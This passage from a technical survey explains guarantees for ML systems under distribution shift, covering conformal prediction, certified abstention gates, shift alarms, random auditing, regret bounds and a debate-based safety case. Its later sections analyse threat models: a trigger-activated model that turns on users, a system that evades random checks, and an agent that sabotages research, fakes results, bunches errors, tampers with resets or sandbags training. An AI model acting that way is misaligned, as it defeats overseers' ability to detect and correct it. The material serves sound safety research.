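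Up to its first mistake, the model works from the same intermediate results as a correct solution. The chance that the chain goes wrong is therefore at most the sum, over the steps, of the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it was right. A wrong step contains at least one token for which the model preferred a wrong choice, so it gave the right token a probability of at most one half, at a loss of at least ln 2. Averaged over the k tokens in a step, that is at least (ln 2)/k. This turns a limit on the average loss per step into a limit on how often steps fail, and the risk of the whole task is at most

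(B · k / ln 2) · [ Σ R̂ᵢ + Σ discᵢ + sampling terms ]

where B is the highest possible loss and R̂ᵢ is the average loss on the examples of step i. The shift term, discᵢ, is the largest difference that any model in the class shows between its risk on the training examples of step i and its risk on the same step in the target task. Because each of these risks depends on the correct answers, unlabelled data can't supply the term.

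The theorem helps explain how these models generalise. Because one model handles every step, the sampling terms for a task of T steps grow like √T rather than T. In experiments on a symbolic benchmark and on school mathematics problems, models that had learned to write out their steps could also solve longer or differently composed problems. On the symbolic tasks, models without intermediate steps failed to do this.

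The bound is too demanding to serve as a certificate. The final loss cannot exceed B, so the bound is informative only if the terms in square brackets sum to less than (ln 2)/k. For a task of ten steps with 20 tokens each, that threshold is 0.035, or 0.0035 per step to cover ordinary errors, shift and sampling together. At 95 per cent confidence, one of the sampling terms alone would exceed the whole allowance unless the developer had more than 1.2 million labelled examples of each step.

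The shift term also covers only differences between the training steps and the steps of a correct solution. Once the model makes a mistake, it continues from a state that no correct solution contains, and Liang and colleagues say that their treatment of this drift "is not itself a distributional guarantee". The bound counts the whole chain as wrong if it contains any mistake. That is reasonable for a mathematics test, but an agent that can delete files or transfer money may do most of its damage after the first wrong step.

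## Guarantees that detect a change and then abstain or adjust

A developer who cannot predict how much deployment will differ from testing can build a system that responds to the difference. The system might decline to answer unfamiliar inputs, or require more confidence before answering once errors become common. Such a guarantee usually covers only the answers the system gives. Its value depends on how many inputs the system declines and how much harm occurs before the change is detected.

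### Split conformal prediction

Many of these methods start from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that gives a chosen error rate. The split version keeps those examples separate from the training data and works with any classifier that assigns a probability to each possible answer. It outputs a set of answers that should usually include the right one.

Suppose a clinic's model chooses between flu, a cold and Covid, and the clinic wants the set to contain the right diagnosis for 80 per cent of patients. The developer takes nine patients who were not in the training data and whose diagnoses she knows. She gives each a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. In order, the scores are

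0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.16, 0.24, 0.37, 0.62, 0.85

For n examples and an error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.62 or less, or equivalently a probability of at least 0.38.

| Patient | Flu | Cold | Covid | Prediction set |
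|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | flu |
| B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | flu, cold |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | empty |

If the clinic acts only on sets with exactly one diagnosis, it uses the model's answer for A and leaves B and C to a doctor.

The proof assumes that the ten patients, the original nine and the new one, are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. Ignoring ties, the set misses the right diagnosis only if that rank is ninth or tenth, so the probability of a miss is 20 per cent. This holds for any model, although a poor one will produce larger sets. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. For example, cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. But exchangeability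 fails when the patients change over time, for example if flu season starts after the ninth patient and makes the tenth more likely to have flu.

The 80 per cent is an average over all patients, including those whom the clinic passes to a doctor. Suppose half of all patients get a set with all three diagnoses, which cannot be wrong. The 20 per cent of misses that the guarantee permits could then all fall on the other half, whose single diagnoses would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. An operator who acts on single diagnoses needs a limit on selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers that the system gives.

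### Certifying only the answers given

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, limit selective risk directly with a gate that lets a model's answer through only if its confidence score is above a threshold. The developer runs the gate on a fresh labelled sample, counts the errors among the answers that pass, and certifies the gate if the exact binomial limit on their error rate is below her target. She does this separately for each tool, content policy or patient group, because a gate that is safe on average may be unsafe for one of them.

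Getting a certificate at all is difficult. If the target is an error rate of at most 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the true rate is 5 per cent, a single gate needs 179 passing examples to have an 80 per cent chance of a certificate. If fifty gates split the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure between them, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9 per cent, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A gate without a certificate stays closed, so its inputs are refused. For an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B that chose the right tool call 83 per cent of the time, a single certified gate let through 79 per cent of calls at a target precision of 80 per cent, but only 17 per cent at a target of 90 per cent.

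These certificates assume a fixed distribution. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested similar certificates under changed distributions, using language models that pick from a list of options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They combined several signs of uncertainty into one risk score, fitted it partly on two practice shifts, and certified a threshold for at most 10 per cent error among the answers given. Then they moved the models to new subjects, changed how common each answer was, and added requests that none of the options fitted. The error rate exceeded 10 per cent in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 when the model answered only if a conformal set contained a single option.

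That is a good result, since the certificate allows about 3 failures in 27 even when nothing changes. But the tests share models and data, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent trials. Saeed and colleagues also say no guarantee is possible for shifts the developer has not seen, and for those they report only how often the limit failed.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated what conformal prediction still guarantees without its main assumption. If the held-out examples and the new one are independent but come from different distributions, the set contains the right answer with probability at least

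1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ TV(Pᵢ, P_new)

where TV is the total variation distance, Pᵢ is the distribution behind example i, and wᵢ is that example's share of the total weight. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every example the same weight. A developer can instead give old examples less, provided she fixes the weights in advance.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out examples and a target of 90 per cent. Of the examples, 800 are old and come from a distribution at a distance of 0.1 from the present one, and the other 200 are recent and match it. With equal weights, the guarantee drops by 16 points to 74 per cent. If each old example counts for a tenth as much as a recent one, the drop is under 6 points, but the threshold is less stable because it depends mostly on the 200 recent examples. The developer also can't calculate the drop without knowing the distances, the same obstacle she faced with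 the total variation inequality.

A change of dataset can remove coverage entirely. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied agents that first classify network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack, and then identify the attack tool. Each stage gives a set of possible answers. Because a mistake at either stage spoils the result, each is allowed half of the 10 per cent error permitted overall. In familiar conditions, both sets contained the right answers for 92.7 per cent of the traffic on average. Li then tested the first stage with six language models, applying the models and thresholds from each of two datasets to the other. Across the 12 combinations, with 2,000 samples in each, the sets contained the right answer for none of the 24,000 samples.

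Some of the models were still fairly accurate, and two ranked the right category first on 77 to 78 per cent of the unfamiliar traffic in one direction. But the models had been so confident on their own datasets that the thresholds were very strict. One threshold required a probability of at least 98.8 per cent, while the right category never got more than 86.6 per cent on the new traffic.

A developer could have noticed this without any labels, because between 96 and 100 per cent of the sets were empty, when at most about 5 per cent should be in familiar conditions. An agent that hands every empty set to a human analyst would have handed over almost everything, including many cases that it had right. The non-empty sets are more worrying. One model produced an empty set for 95.7 per cent of the traffic, and the other 86 or so of its 2,000 sets were all wrong.

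When only the inputs have shifted, the usual repair is to reweight the held-out examples to match deployment, as with the snowy pictures. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four classifiers that screen prompts for harm. The weights came from a second classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representations. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated old and new inputs perfectly. Every old example then looked irrelevant to the new conditions and received the same minimum weight, so the procedure changed nothing and gave no warning. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma under a shift over time. Leong did not measure this for other shifts.

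### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up on estimating the shift and let the errors set the threshold. Their method needs to learn, after each prediction, whether the set contained the right answer. It then updates the error rate αₜ that it uses to build the next set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

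The share of misses over T rounds differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). If αₜ starts at 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000. The result holds for any sequence of inputs and answers, including one that an attacker chooses. When αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so αₜ rises. When αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Since αₜ can't leave this range by more than one step, misses can't stay above or below the target rate for long.

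But the bound does not guarantee coverage at any particular moment. In the example, an attacker could cause 23 misses in a row before the sets grow to include every possible answer. A method that included every answer on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth would also meet the long-run target. Neither behaviour is acceptable in a hospital, because a good average over 10,000 patients doesn't help those who arrive while the sets are missing the correct answer.

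*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method meant to keep the error rate of released answers within a limit at all times. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5 per cent of a chatbot's released answers to fail an automatic check, at any time and on that hospital's own patients. The method tries 15 confidence thresholds at once and keeps an imaginary stake for each. With a limit of 20 per cent and a moderate bet, for example, every correct answer that clears a threshold multiplies its stake by 1.1, and every wrong one multiplies it by 0.6. If the true error rate at that threshold is 20 per cent or more, the stake can't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. The method releases answers at the loosest threshold whose stake has passed a set level. At 95 per cent confidence, that level is nearly 500 times the starting stake,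 and reaching it takes at least 66 correct answers at this bet.

The guarantee is stronger than one on a long-run average but has more conditions. The error rate must not fall when the threshold is loosened, and changes within each period must stay within a budget. The allowance above the limit also shrinks only as released answers accumulate. The method needs a verdict even on the answers it withholds, since otherwise no stake could grow before the first release. A hospital that can check every answer before release could block the failures itself, so the method is useful mainly where the verdict comes after release.

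To test the new method under shift, Khosravi and Huo took medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorted them by the model's confidence, and rearranged them into 16 hostile orders, with ten runs of each. The new method exceeded the limit in none of the 160 runs, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in 135. The comparison is a little unfair to adaptive conformal inference, which wasn't designed to control the error rate among released answers at every moment.

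The abstract describes it as the only method of the ten compared that kept within the limit and still released answers in every setting. It did keep within the limit when the questions were put in hostile orders, but it released no answers in 9 of those 16 settings, which contradicts the abstract. Refusing every question counts as zero risk, so those 9 settings also lower its average error, which was 3.2 per cent. It did much better with the questions in ordinary order, with no violations in 480 runs, and on eight benchmarks it answered between 29 and 72 per cent of the questions.

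### Learning with a right to reject

The methods so far keep the model fixed and adjust a threshold. Two lines of theory concern what a learner could guarantee for any new inputs if it were allowed to abstain.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner n labelled examples from the training distribution and n unlabelled inputs from deployment. An attacker may have chosen the deployment inputs with full knowledge of the learner. The learner answers some of them and rejects the rest. If the correct answers follow some model in a class of VC dimension d, both before and after the change, then with high probability

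- the share of deployment inputs that get a wrong answer is at most about √(d/n), and
- the share of inputs from the *training* distribution that the learner would reject is also at most about √(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by rejecting everything.

The algorithm first fits a model h to the labelled training examples. It then searches the same class for a second model that agrees with h on almost all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such model is left. At that point, h is not wrong on many of the remaining inputs. The correct model also agrees with h on almost all the training examples, so if it disagreed with h on many of the remaining inputs, the search would not have ended.

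This method resembles Rosenfeld and Garg's hostile critic, but here the learner uses the disagreements to choose which inputs to refuse. It also avoids the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, for two reasons. It assumes that one model in the class is correct on both the training and deployment data, which makes λ zero, and it lets the learner reject inputs where the training data do not determine the answer.

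Only the size of the shift limits how many inputs the learner rejects in deployment. If 29 per cent of drives move from dry roads to snow and the training pictures don't show how to handle snow, the learner may reject all of that 29 per cent, plus the usual small share. If an attacker writes all the inputs, the learner may reject all of them. Large models also need too many examples for the bound to be useful. With d = 100 and a million examples, √(d/n) is 1 per cent, but for a language model the bound is vacuous, like the earlier ones based on VC dimension.

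Searching for a rival can also require too much computation. It is as hard as finding the best fit to noisy labels, which is easy for intervals on a line but intractable in general for linear classifiers with many features. Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that a somewhat easier kind of learning, in which only one type of label is noisy, is enough. Efficient algorithms followed in 2024 for richer classes, such as intersections of linear classifiers, but they work only when the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian.

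### Accepting or rejecting the whole deployment

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) replaces distances such as d, which are hard to calculate, with a test that a computer can run quickly. The learner again has labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, but now it makes one decision about all the deployment inputs together. Either the test accepts, and the learner's model has a low error rate in deployment with high probability, or the test rejects, and the learner provides no model. The test must also accept, with high probability, when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out a test that always rejects.

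When the classifier is linear and the training inputs are Gaussian, a test can compare the averages, variances and similar statistics of the deployment inputs with those of a Gaussian. It can also check whether few deployment inputs lie in the narrow region where classifiers that fit the training data disagree. If so, the chosen classifier makes few errors on the deployment inputs, whichever of those classifiers is correct.

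The 2023 paper gives efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, their intersections and decision trees when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniformly random strings of bits. Work in 2025 extended the approach to some small neural networks, including those with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units. This is progress, since no efficient algorithm had existed even for linear classifiers without strong assumptions about deployment. The results are still far from covering a chatbot, because prompts do not follow a Gaussian and no known test of this kind covers a network with many layers and billions of parameters.

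The original test may reject an entire deployment over even a tiny, harmless change. Later versions tolerate moderate shifts. Goldwasser and her co-authors' approach, which refuses individual inputs, would be more practical for a product with millions of users if it could be computed.

Both theories need a model in the class that is accurate before and after the change. Neither helps when the right answers change but the inputs don't, because no test on unlabelled inputs can detect that.

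### Alarms that use inputs and scores

In practice, developers usually rely on statistical alarms that compare recent traffic with a reference sample. These alarms need no labels, a large advantage when labels take days or weeks to arrive. Leong tested one such alarm on the four safety classifiers. It compares the last 100 or 200 harm scores with a stored reference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. The alarm goes off if the gap exceeds a threshold that Leong set by simulating traffic without a shift.

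Across 800 streams with five kinds of shift, the alarm detected the change in 86.8 per cent, counting only those where it stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 inputs. The task was easier than these encouraging figures suggest, because the reference traffic was harmless and most of the new traffic was harmful, so the scores were bound to move. Leong acknowledges that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on a realistic mixture of traffic, unless the developer recalibrated the alarm on similar traffic.

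The changes an alarm can detect depend on the statistic it monitors. Saeed and colleagues found that alarms based on confidence or on internal representations missed changes in how common each answer was. A simple test on the counts of predicted answers in each batch of 50 detected 95 to 99 per cent of these changes.

They also found that an input's unfamiliarity did not reliably predict whether a model would get it wrong. The models gave wrong answers with high confidence to some knowledge questions that resembled the calibration data. An unfamiliar set of requests turned out to be easy. They therefore left the distance from familiar data out of their risk score and used it only to choose between thresholds, which made little difference to the results.

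Attackers can search for inputs that keep the scores looking normal. As a defence, Leong compared the main classifier's score with a second classifier's. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, large disagreements exposed 37 of 49 attacks that the main classifier had scored as safe. But an attacker who knew about the comparison and had access to the internals of two related classifiers got both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe.

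### Changes that leave the inputs looking the same

Priye and colleagues compared a visible and an invisible shift in the same system, a classifier that identifies what a user wants from a short request. They certified its gate for 90 per cent precision and then changed the deployment conditions, using five trained models and 30 repetitions for each.

In the visible case, the share of requests that the system could not handle increased. When these reached 30 per cent of the traffic, precision dropped to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting with the true proportions raised it to 93.5 per cent, but the gate then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated proportions, the gate answered 68.7 per cent of requests, but precision was 86.7 per cent, still below the target.

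In the invisible case, the requests stayed the same but some confident, correct answers were turned into errors, as would happen if a company renamed its departments but the classifier kept using the old names. Reweighting cannot help here, because the old and new requests are identical and every weight is therefore 1. Only fresh labels helped. When 5 per cent of the confident answers had become wrong, a new certificate restored precision to 91.3 per cent, with the gate answering about half of the requests. At 10 per cent, no repetition of the experiment produced a certificate.

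Detecting such a change is slow. The monitor labelled 5 per cent of the traffic and tested for a change at 40 checkpoints. It detected a shift of 2.5 per cent within 2,000 requests only 11.3 per cent of the time. Five per cent of 2,000 requests is 100 labels, and the shift would add two or three errors among them, which is well within ordinary variation. It would add about 50 errors across all 2,000 requests.

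### Using a broken bound as the alarm

A generalisation bound can itself serve as the reference for an alarm. Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up mugs, with a PAC-Bayes limit of 10 per cent on its failure rate. If the arm then fails much more often than that, it has probably left the distribution that the bound covers. Suppose it fails in a share Ĉ of n new attempts, and the certified limit is C̄. If the new conditions were no harder than the old ones, the probability of at least that many failures would be no more than

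exp(−2n(Ĉ − C̄)²)

whenever Ĉ is above C̄, provided that the certificate itself is true. The alarm sounds when this falls below 5 per cent. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, it sounded after 4 objects in simulation and after 3 with the real arm.

This alarm depends on outcomes, so harmless changes rarely set it off. A drone did about as well in a simulated flight among differently arranged obstacles as it had in training. Two standard detectors that use the network's outputs raised an alarm on 100 and 98.6 per cent of the test batches, while Farid and colleagues' detectors did so on 0.1 per cent. Their alarm can also detect changes that no sensor records. The drone navigated using a depth image, which does not show wind, but a fan blowing at up to 5 metres per second eventually set off the alarm because the drone was flying closer to the obstacles.

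The drawback is that the robot has to fail repeatedly before the alarm triggers. If the certified limit on the failure rate is 10 per cent, at least five of ten attempts must fail to trigger it. If a shift doubles the failure rate to 20 per cent, detection takes about 150 attempts, of which 30 will have failed. When the researchers placed the obstacles closer together, ten real flights were not enough to trigger an alarm. Dropping 30 bowls to detect a shift is acceptable, but crashing a passenger vehicle 30 times is not. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting failures in new environments instead of waiting for them to happen, which would require a model of how the robot behaves there.

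Alarms based on inputs can sound before anyone is hurt, but they miss changes in the right answer for a given input and go off for changes that don't matter. Alarms based on outcomes respond to changes that matter, but only after some harm has occurred. Running both is sensible, and conformal methods with continuing feedback do something similar. Neither alarm is much use against a catastrophe that happens once, because there are no later failures to prevent.

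### Where declining to answer is safe

All these guarantees treat a refusal as harmless. This is often reasonable for a chatbot that declines to suggest a drug dose, because the user can ask a pharmacist. But a security agent that declines to classify an attack leaves it running until an analyst responds. After a shift like the one Li tested, the analysts would receive nearly all the traffic at once. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending large amounts of strange but harmless data.

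A machine in motion can't abstain. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that brakes on a motorway may cause a crash. These systems need a fallback, such as the simpler controller that takes over in some aircraft when a monitor detects trouble. The guarantee then also depends on the fallback being safe in the conditions that triggered the alarm.

Refusals can also fall heavily on particular users. In one experiment by Priye and colleagues on requests to a home assistant, each gate could cover only one kind of request, and on average fewer than 6 of the 18 kinds had a certified gate. The error rate among answered requests met its target, but people who made the other kinds of request got no answers.

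Even a missing answer can do harm if software misreads it as a judgement about the prompt. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score prompts for harm, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. Each model used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. A program that reads an empty reply as a low default score would let every prompt through.

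## Keeping the guarantee current by random checks and continued training

Developers usually collect the certification sample before deployment and hope that the deployment cases resemble it. They can instead wait for the deployment cases to arrive and draw the sample at random from those. Sampling this way lets them ensure the i.i.d. condition themselves, for as long as they are willing to pay for checks.

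### Checking deployment cases at random

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued online about what such checks achieve. They were discussing a proposal by Paul Christiano in which people make forecasts for randomly chosen questions from a large set, and a model trained on those forecasts answers the rest. Hubinger liked the proposal because somebody could check any of the model's answers against what people would have said, a property he called verifiability. Checking a random sample of the answers shows how the model behaves on average in deployment, even if deployment looks nothing like training.

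Shah thought this was the ordinary i.i.d. argument under a new name. The developer randomly splits the deployment data into cases she checks and cases she doesn't, and the usual theorem extends the result from the checked cases to the unchecked ones. The two men ended up with fairly similar views. Both accepted Shah's division of the problem, in which similarity between training and checked cases makes a model capable, while similarity between checked and unchecked cases is what matters for safety.

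Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a week, and graders check 10,000 of them at random and find 20 harmful. The exact binomial upper limit on the harmful share is about 0.29 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence the week contained no more than about 2,900 harmful answers. The limit holds even if this week's users differed from last week's or influenced each other, because the randomness comes from choosing which answers to check. Hoeffding showed that his inequality also holds for draws without replacement from a fixed list, which is how the graders sample here.

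The limit applies only to that week, and users already have the answers by the time the graders finish. The developer can wait for the checks on a batch of forecasts before she uses the rest, but a running service has to keep answering. If graders check 1 per cent of answers and the chatbot suddenly starts to fail every time, the first failure they catch will on average be the hundredth. There is a 5 per cent chance that they miss all of the first 298.

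The system must also be unable to tell which cases will be checked. Hubinger and Shah discussed a model that behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a large published number that nobody is known to have factored, and then turns on its users. A test before release would miss this, but random checks after the factoring would catch it, since the model would fail on checked and unchecked cases alike. A system that could recognise the checks would escape detection, but Hubinger thought it would not be hard to make the selection of cases unpredictable.

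Checking the model's answers is the harder problem. To save labour, Hubinger wanted a person to judge whether the model's justification for an answer was convincing, instead of working the answer out again. Shah objected that this assumes whatever convinces people is true. Hubinger shared the concern but pointed out that other proposals for supervising advanced AI rest on much the same assumption. AISI likewise lists failed human oversight as one way a model that does well on its training loss can still act unsafely. Even a perfect check would give only an average-case guarantee, which Hubinger regarded as a big win but not a replacement for worst-case guarantees.

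### Regret bounds

Random checks measure an error rate, and the developer can also train on what they reveal. The theory of online learning limits the losses of a learner that does this indefinitely. In each round t, the learner picks a model hₜ, suffers a loss ℓₜ(hₜ), and updates. Its *regret* after T rounds is

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(hₜ) − min Σ ℓₜ(h)

where both sums run over all the rounds and the minimum is over the models h in some comparison class. In other words, regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model anyone could have picked with hindsight. In the standard setting, online convex optimisation, the losses come from what Zhang, in *Research Statement*, calls an unknown adversary. The inputs can therefore drift, repeat or arrive in the worst possible order.

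The best-known algorithm, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003, takes a small step downhill after each round. If wₜ is the learner's current list of parameters and gₜ the gradient of the loss there, the next list is wₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the step size (a list that leaves the permitted region goes back to the nearest point in it). Let u be the best fixed list in hindsight. Expanding the square gives

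‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²G²

where G is the largest possible length of a gradient. If the losses are convex, meaning that they curve upwards like a bowl, the learner's excess loss in the round is at most gₜ·(wₜ − u). So whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next step brings it closer to u. It can't keep doing this for ever, because it was never further away than the width D of the permitted region. Adding up the rounds and choosing the best η gives

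Regret ≤ D · G · √T

The argument doesn't use probability, so it needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, this one only totals the observed results, and it holds because the learner could adjust in response to them.

With D · G equal to 1, a million decisions give a regret of at most 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. If the best fixed model would have failed on 0.2 per cent of them, the learner's average loss is at most 0.3 per cent. A thousand extra misdirected tickets in a million is a nuisance for a program that sorts support tickets, but if a loss of 1 means that a program has wiped a hospital's records, the same theorem allows that to happen a thousand extra times. More data doesn't lower the bound on total regret, which grows with √T while only the average shrinks. The bound also allows the thousand failures to come one after another, a weakness it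 shares with adaptive conformal inference.

The bound can even allow a learner to make more errors later if it made few earlier. A learner that makes no errors in its first 999,000 decisions could get the last thousand all wrong and still satisfy the bound, even if some fixed model would have got all of those right.

The learner needs feedback on only a random sample of its decisions. If graders check a random 1 per cent of the million decisions, the learner trains on 10,000 and has a regret of at most 100 on those. Each checked decision represents a hundred, so the expected regret over the whole million is at most 10,000. That bound is ten times worse than if graders checked every decision, but they do a hundredth of the checking, which would be worthwhile for many products.

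### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Online learning matters most for systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied systems that learn to act by copying an expert. In the usual method, a model learns to predict the expert's actions from recordings of what the expert saw and did, for example while driving a car. An ordinary generalisation bound then limits the model's error rate ε on the situations that the expert meets. But the expert stays in lane, so once the model drifts out of it, it sees images that are not in the recordings, and one error can lead to many.

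An earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell limits the extra damage over T steps to T²ε, where ε is the error rate per step and each step can do at most 1 unit of damage. The chance of an error during the run is roughly Tε, and the first error can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the theorem allows 100 units of extra damage per run, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. In some problems the damage does grow with the square of T, so a better proof could not remove the square in general.

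The remedy by Ross and colleagues, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), is to collect data where the model itself goes. First the expert drives and a model learns from him. Then the model drives while the expert labels each situation with what he would have done there. A new model learns from all the data so far, drives in its turn, and so on. Each new model is a move in an online learning game, in which the losses change because the previous model changed the situations. If the learning method has vanishing average regret, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the models has a low error rate on the situations that it brings about itself. The expected number of disagreements with the expert is then about Tε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best single model on all the data collected. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering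 a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

For other kinds of cost, the bound is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back into the lane within a few steps, u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't recover it, so u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to T²ε. The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. It also depends on letting the learner make them, which is harmless in a racing game. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) points out that all earlier theory of imitation assumed an environment that restarts, so that a crash in one run doesn't affect the next.

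### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021 Christiano proposed dealing with reversible mistakes first. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average over a long period matters. For this to hold, the AI must be unable to do serious damage, seize resources or corrupt its own training before its developers can retrain it. The inputs can shift by any amount. The system will do badly for a while after each shift, but retraining will correct it before it does much harm. Christiano hoped developers could then concentrate on finding a good training objective.

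Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use his formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from one. With a perfect objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system should be at most of the order of

ρ · k · √T

For a program that approves expenses, a bad decision might cost at most £10, and retraining might happen every ten decisions. Over a million decisions, ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a total of £100,000, or 10p per decision. If one decision could cost £1 billion, the same formula gives £10 trillion, which is too large to serve as a guarantee.

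A system can do harm even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano himself described a world in which safeguards slow every large change, but things still go wrong through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands. Retraining can't prevent this if the people who score the decisions can't tell which ones were bad.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues try to supply the missing score in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses an agent for its own research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results.

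The agent learns through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a judge's ruling determines the reward. In the proposed version, the first system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the second assigns each a probability. The debate follows only one line of disagreement, until it reaches a question simple enough for a model of human judgement to settle. The game is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both systems.

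The agent then works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people a week or two. Debate scores every action, and the agent keeps training on the scores. At the end it sends out something like a research paper. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company then resets the data centre.

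The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues state the argument as a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The first term is Christiano's, and the second covers mistakes that debate fails to catch. In the expenses example, with ε′ at 1 per cent, each term comes to £100,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is £1 million and the second is £10 million. So in a long deployment, nearly all the permitted loss comes from errors in the scoring, which retraining on the same scores will not remove.

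For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be and ask how many errors sabotage would take. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions in a run, with an error rate of 1 per cent, and ruining a paper undetected takes 30 bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run would be below one in a million. But an agent trying to cause harm won't spread its errors at random. The average alone guarantees only that the chance is at most one in three, because if more than a third of runs had 30 or more errors, the average would exceed the expected 10 per run. The reset between runs is meant to stop errors from adding up, and frequent retraining makes it harder for the agent to bunch them within a run. They warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating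 because they are the same system.

When the stakes are high, they say, the third and fourth claims fail. The fourth fails by definition, since a few errors are enough to cause disaster. The third fails because training after an error comes too late, so the developer would need some other assurance that the agent hadn't behaved well only while training could change it. One idea is to apply debate to several candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They expect this to help with the third claim but only partly repair the fourth.

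There are serious gaps at low stakes too. A debater might deliberately avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee against this and don't know how to get one. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but so far not when the debaters have little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

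### Whether the comparison class contains a good model

Low regret guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the best model in the comparison class, and every model in the class may be bad. Suppose each model in the class always names the same person as prime minister, and half of the questions come before an election that changes the prime minister and half after. The best of these models is wrong half the time, so a learner could also be wrong half the time and have no regret.

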